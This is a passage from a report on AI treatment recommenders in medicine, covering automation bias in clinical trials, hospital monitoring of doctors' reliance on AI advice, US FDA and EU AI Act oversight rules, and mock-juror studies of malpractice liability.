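| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

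Experts nonetheless rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit to patients because treatment failure was rare, and two weeks is too short to show what an infant gains from an early heart diagnosis. The ratings may also overstate the benefit, because the experts judged written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve a rating without improving the treatment.

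The trial provides unusually direct evidence that clinicians under-used good advice, which was the main problem with the alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The sample had only 42 bad alerts, so the trial gives little evidence of how often clinicians would follow a wrong one.

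In the first study, Penda had reduced this under-use by coaching clinicians. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Managers then told each clinician how her rate compared with her colleagues' and sent experienced users to help. The rate fell to 20%. This approach makes sense when nearly all alerts are sound, but with a less accurate program it would also push clinicians to follow more bad advice.

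The absence of an alert also did not reliably mean that the treatment was correct. Korom and colleagues report that reviewers found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the treatment check ended on green, compared with 68% where it ended on red. The colours therefore helped distinguish visits with errors from those without, although reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. A clinician who reads the green tick as approval may stop looking for problems the program missed.

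For cancer treatment, such a checker could warn an oncologist who prescribes doxorubicin to a patient with a weak heart, provided that it can read the old ultrasound report. She would also stay in the habit of planning treatment herself. However, this approach depends on the doctor having a reasonable plan to check, which a non-specialist may not have. The checker would also have to detect inferior regimens as well as dangerous ones.

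### What a cancer hospital could monitor

A hospital that buys a recommender could start by running it silently. Specialists would review a sample of cases in which its advice differed from the doctors' choices, and some in which the two agreed, without knowing which was which. This would show how accurate the program is for the hospital's own patients before any doctor can defer to it. Once doctors use it, the hospital could monitor their responses in several ways:

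| Measure | What it can show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by type of doctor | Whether non-specialists accept far more than specialists | Penda tracked unresolved alerts for each clinician |
| Specialist review of decisions | Whether doctors accepted and overruled the right recommendations | Experts reviewed 1,000 alerts and responses in the Penda trial |
| Planted test cases | How often doctors follow advice known to be right or wrong | Common in experiments, only proposed here as a routine check |

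Penda's methods worked in primary care, and all three measures are still proposals for cancer recommenders. The acceptance rate is the easiest to collect, but it doesn't show why doctors accept the advice. If breast cancer specialists accept 75% of breast cancer recommendations and other oncologists accept 97%, the hospital could review the other oncologists' decisions to see whether they are deferring sensibly or may have stopped checking.

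Specialists should review accepted recommendations as well as overruled ones. A hospital that reviews only overruled recommendations will find cases where doctors rejected good advice, but it will miss commission errors, in which doctors followed bad advice. If the recommender is wrong for 12% of patients and a non-specialist accepts nearly everything, a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would contain about 12 wrong ones. A small hospital may need to borrow specialists from a larger one.

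Planted cases would measure both switching rates most directly. Doctors would record a plan for an invented patient, see a recommendation and make a final choice. The hospital should run these tests in separate sessions so that no invented recommendation can reach a real patient. The tests should include sound advice as well as errors, because otherwise doctors could pass by rejecting everything. The hospital shouldn't judge individual doctors on a handful of cases, since a doctor who follows five of ten wrong recommendations might have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Pooling the results of 20 non-specialists would give a much more precise estimate for the group, though probably an optimistic one, because they would know they were being tested.

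## Can the law rely on the doctor to catch the system's errors?

US and EU law both rely on doctors to catch a treatment recommender's mistakes, but neither clearly requires anyone to show that a non-specialist can do it. In the US, a recommender can be exempt from medical device regulation if a doctor can check the basis of its advice. The EU's AI Act requires developers and hospitals to make human oversight possible, though its duties for medical devices probably won't apply until August 2028. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the risk of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice they doubt.

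### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it interprets the four conditions for the exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
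2. It works with medical information, such as a pathology report, a guideline or a published study.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and is not intended to replace her judgement.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A developer does not need FDA clearance or approval to sell a program that meets all four conditions. That leaves the doctor as the main check on a product that may never have been through a clinical trial (Watson had not).

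Small differences in design can decide whether a program qualifies for the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's document, gives examples. Software that reads a patient's mutations from a genetic sequencing file and recommends approved drugs is a device. But if the doctor types in the result of an authorised mutation test for lung cancer, software that lists the matching drugs can be exempt, even though it may give the doctor the same advice.

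### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. The agency's commissioner described the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation, but *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, concludes that most of the earlier policy remains.

The main change concerns software that recommends a single treatment. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that the 2022 guidance required a list of options, partly because automation bias may be more likely when software gives only one answer. Under the new guidance, software that recommends only one treatment still fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software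 meets the other conditions. Covington points out that the guidance does not explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

A cancer recommender may not need this concession, because a ranked list already satisfies the third condition. But if the list marks one regimen "recommended", a doctor who can't judge between the options may treat it much like a single answer.

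FDA also moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. The guidance defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". It warns that this bias can lead to errors of both commission and omission, and that it increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. This passage no longer includes the 2022 remark about single answers.

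Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's analysis, objects that FDA supports its concern with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. This is a fair criticism of the citation, but the clinical experiments described earlier support the concern better. They also suggest that urgency may matter less than how hard the advice is to verify. Choosing chemotherapy is rarely urgent, so a cancer recommender easily passes FDA's urgency test, even though its advice is among the hardest to check.

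### The same review by two doctors

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software closely resembles a cancer recommender. It uses the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, along with clinical study results, to rank approved chemotherapy drugs. The developer has to explain how it selected the studies, provide the full reports with a summary of each study's strength, and identify the studies that best match the patient. The program also has to show the warnings and contraindications from the drugs' labels. A similar program for depression is a device because it does not provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings.

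The example assumes that the doctor has "sufficient time and training to assess the clinical studies". Suppose the program recommends the doxorubicin regimen for the woman with a weak heart. A breast cancer specialist probably knows the main trials. She can quickly see whether the patient resembles the women in those trials and which other regimen would be safer.

The oncologist who usually treats bowel and lung cancer receives the same documents. The label's warning about heart damage could prompt her to look for the old ultrasound report, so the disclosure rules would help with the most dangerous error. But the program might not show that the report is missing, because it uses only the diagnosis and demographic details.

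She would find it much harder to judge whether the trials support this regimen for this patient. Kang questioned Watson's taxane because he knew that lymph node status mattered, and a non-specialist might not have learned that from a full trial report. Checking could also take her more than an hour, as it did for the oncologist who reviewed an LLM system's breast cancer answers.

FDA asks developers to name the intended user, but its definition of a health professional covers anyone with a licence to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and social workers. In its chemotherapy example, FDA does not say that the user must specialise in the patient's cancer. A developer could name "oncologists", which would include our bowel and lung cancer specialist. FDA says that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that users can do the review, so a developer may just be assuming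 that she can.

The exemption conflicts with IBM's promise. A doctor who lacks the expertise a program offers will probably have to rely on the program. The better the product fits that promise, the harder it is to believe that its users will rely primarily on their own judgement.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. A treatment recommender would normally count as high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

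The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer of a cancer recommender would usually be a hospital. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

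- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it safely

Just knowing that the system can be wrong is unlikely to help doctors much in catching its errors. The medical students in the Australian prescribing experiment knew that the software could be wrong, and still made far more errors when it was. A provider could help more by reporting the recommender's error rate for each type of cancer, or by adding a warning when a heart scan is missing.

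In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. In a hospital, for example, the developer designs the screen, but managers decide how many patients a doctor sees and whether she has a specialist to call. Both can affect how well she checks the advice, but neither controls all the conditions she works under.

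The hospital's choice of overseer may matter most. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. If "competence" meant competence in the patient's disease, a hospital could not make a bowel cancer specialist the only overseer of breast cancer recommendations. If it meant only medical qualifications and training in the software, the rule would have the same weakness as the American one. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for choosing a cancer treatment.

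These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. That should include medical devices, so the duties probably won't apply to a recommender regulated as one until August 2028.

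### How mock jurors judge doctors

For now, the main legal pressure on US doctors may come from malpractice law. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. A doctor could therefore face a claim for following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

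*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who followed or rejected an AI system's advice on cancer treatment. The analysis covered 1,356 people, from a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, who passed checks on their attention and understanding. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system advised either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

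Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the medical experts that German courts usually appoint, whose opinions often decide the case.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
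|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The 6.07 corrects an evident misprint, since the paper gives a mean of 60.07 on a seven-point scale.

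In the first experiment, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Agreeing with the AI protected the doctor more than following standard practice did. In the later American sample, the two effects were only 0.42 and 0.29 points. The protection looks much weaker than it did in 2020, although the samples differed and the experiment cannot show why the effects shrank.

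These ratings differ from jury verdicts because participants heard no competing expert witnesses and did not deliberate. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. Every version involved harm, so whenever the doctor rejected the AI's advice, that advice had apparently been right, and some participants may have penalised the doctor for ignoring it.

### Missed findings on scans

Bernstein and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) asked 1,334 US adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 72.9% found the radiologist liable if the AI had detected it and 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. These percentages come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

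When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, fewer of them (48.8%) found the radiologist liable for dismissing a correct alarm about a brain bleed. A doctor who overrules a treatment recommender would similarly benefit if its error rate for patients like hers were published.

Jurors' judgments also depend on whether the doctor reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a 2026 experiment by the same research group, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty when he read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. A hospital might therefore ask doctors to commit to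 an answer before seeing the AI's for legal protection, even without good evidence that this makes them more accurate. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Which way liability pushes

The experiments mostly suggest that liability pushes doctors towards following the AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the 2026 radiology study, says in Penn State's article, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the doctor's caution then causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests.

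The brain bleed figures can be used to estimate roughly how much legal pressure doctors face to follow the AI. Suppose a doctor wants only to avoid losing a lawsuit, and both kinds of mistake are equally likely to harm the patient. Jurors would find her liable 73% of the time for rejecting correct advice and 50% of the time for making the same mistake as the AI. She would therefore be safer following the AI whenever it had more than about a 41% chance of being right.

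This makes no difference for the non-specialist in the earlier example. The system is right in about 76% of her disagreements with it, so following it is better for her patients too. For the specialist, the system is right in only about 45% of disagreements. Her patients would do better if she kept her own view, but she would be legally safer following the system. Liability would therefore discourage the doctor best able to catch the system's errors from overruling it. These figures come from one invented radiology case, so they may not hold for choosing a treatment regimen.

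Some legal scholars argued that because the law protects doctors who provide standard care, the safest way to use AI is to confirm what a doctor would have done anyway (a view that AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports). On that view, doctors would reject unusual advice even when it was better. The dosing experiments give this prediction little support. When the AI advised the unusual dose, the US adults in 2020 rated accepting it as somewhat more reasonable than rejecting it, and the later samples showed no clear difference. Real courts might still put more weight on standard care, particularly if an expert witness explained how far a fivefold dose departs from it.

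NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites.

### Is the doctor's review a real safeguard?

The case for relying on doctors is that they already judge advice from textbooks, guidelines and colleagues without a regulator approving each source. They can also notice facts the software was never given. The intensive care physicians described earlier stopped most unsafe doses, which suggests that review can work when doctors know the field and have formed their own plan. Strict regulation could also delay a recommender that would help patients whose doctors have nobody to ask. The law firm Sidley (2022) argued that FDA's earlier limit on specific recommendations might harm innovation, and that Congress could not have regarded automation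 bias as a reason to deny the exemption.

A review protects patients only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." If a non-specialist has no realistic way to judge a regimen, signing off on it makes her answerable for what Janhonen and colleagues would call decision substitution. The developer benefits from her supposed ability to check the advice, and a patient may sue her rather than the developer when it is wrong.

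The first argument is stronger for facts that any doctor can verify, such as a weak heart, and the second for the choice between regimens. Regulators could therefore exempt a program only if tests show that the least specialised doctors its developer names as users can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If they cannot, the developer could restrict the program to specialists, require a specialist to confirm each plan, or seek approval for it as a device.

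A hospital doesn't have to wait for regulators to act. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and give a reason other than that the system made it. A breast cancer specialist could usually write this note in a sentence or two. If the bowel and lung cancer specialist can't, she hasn't done the review that the American rule assumes, and she should call a colleague before prescribing.
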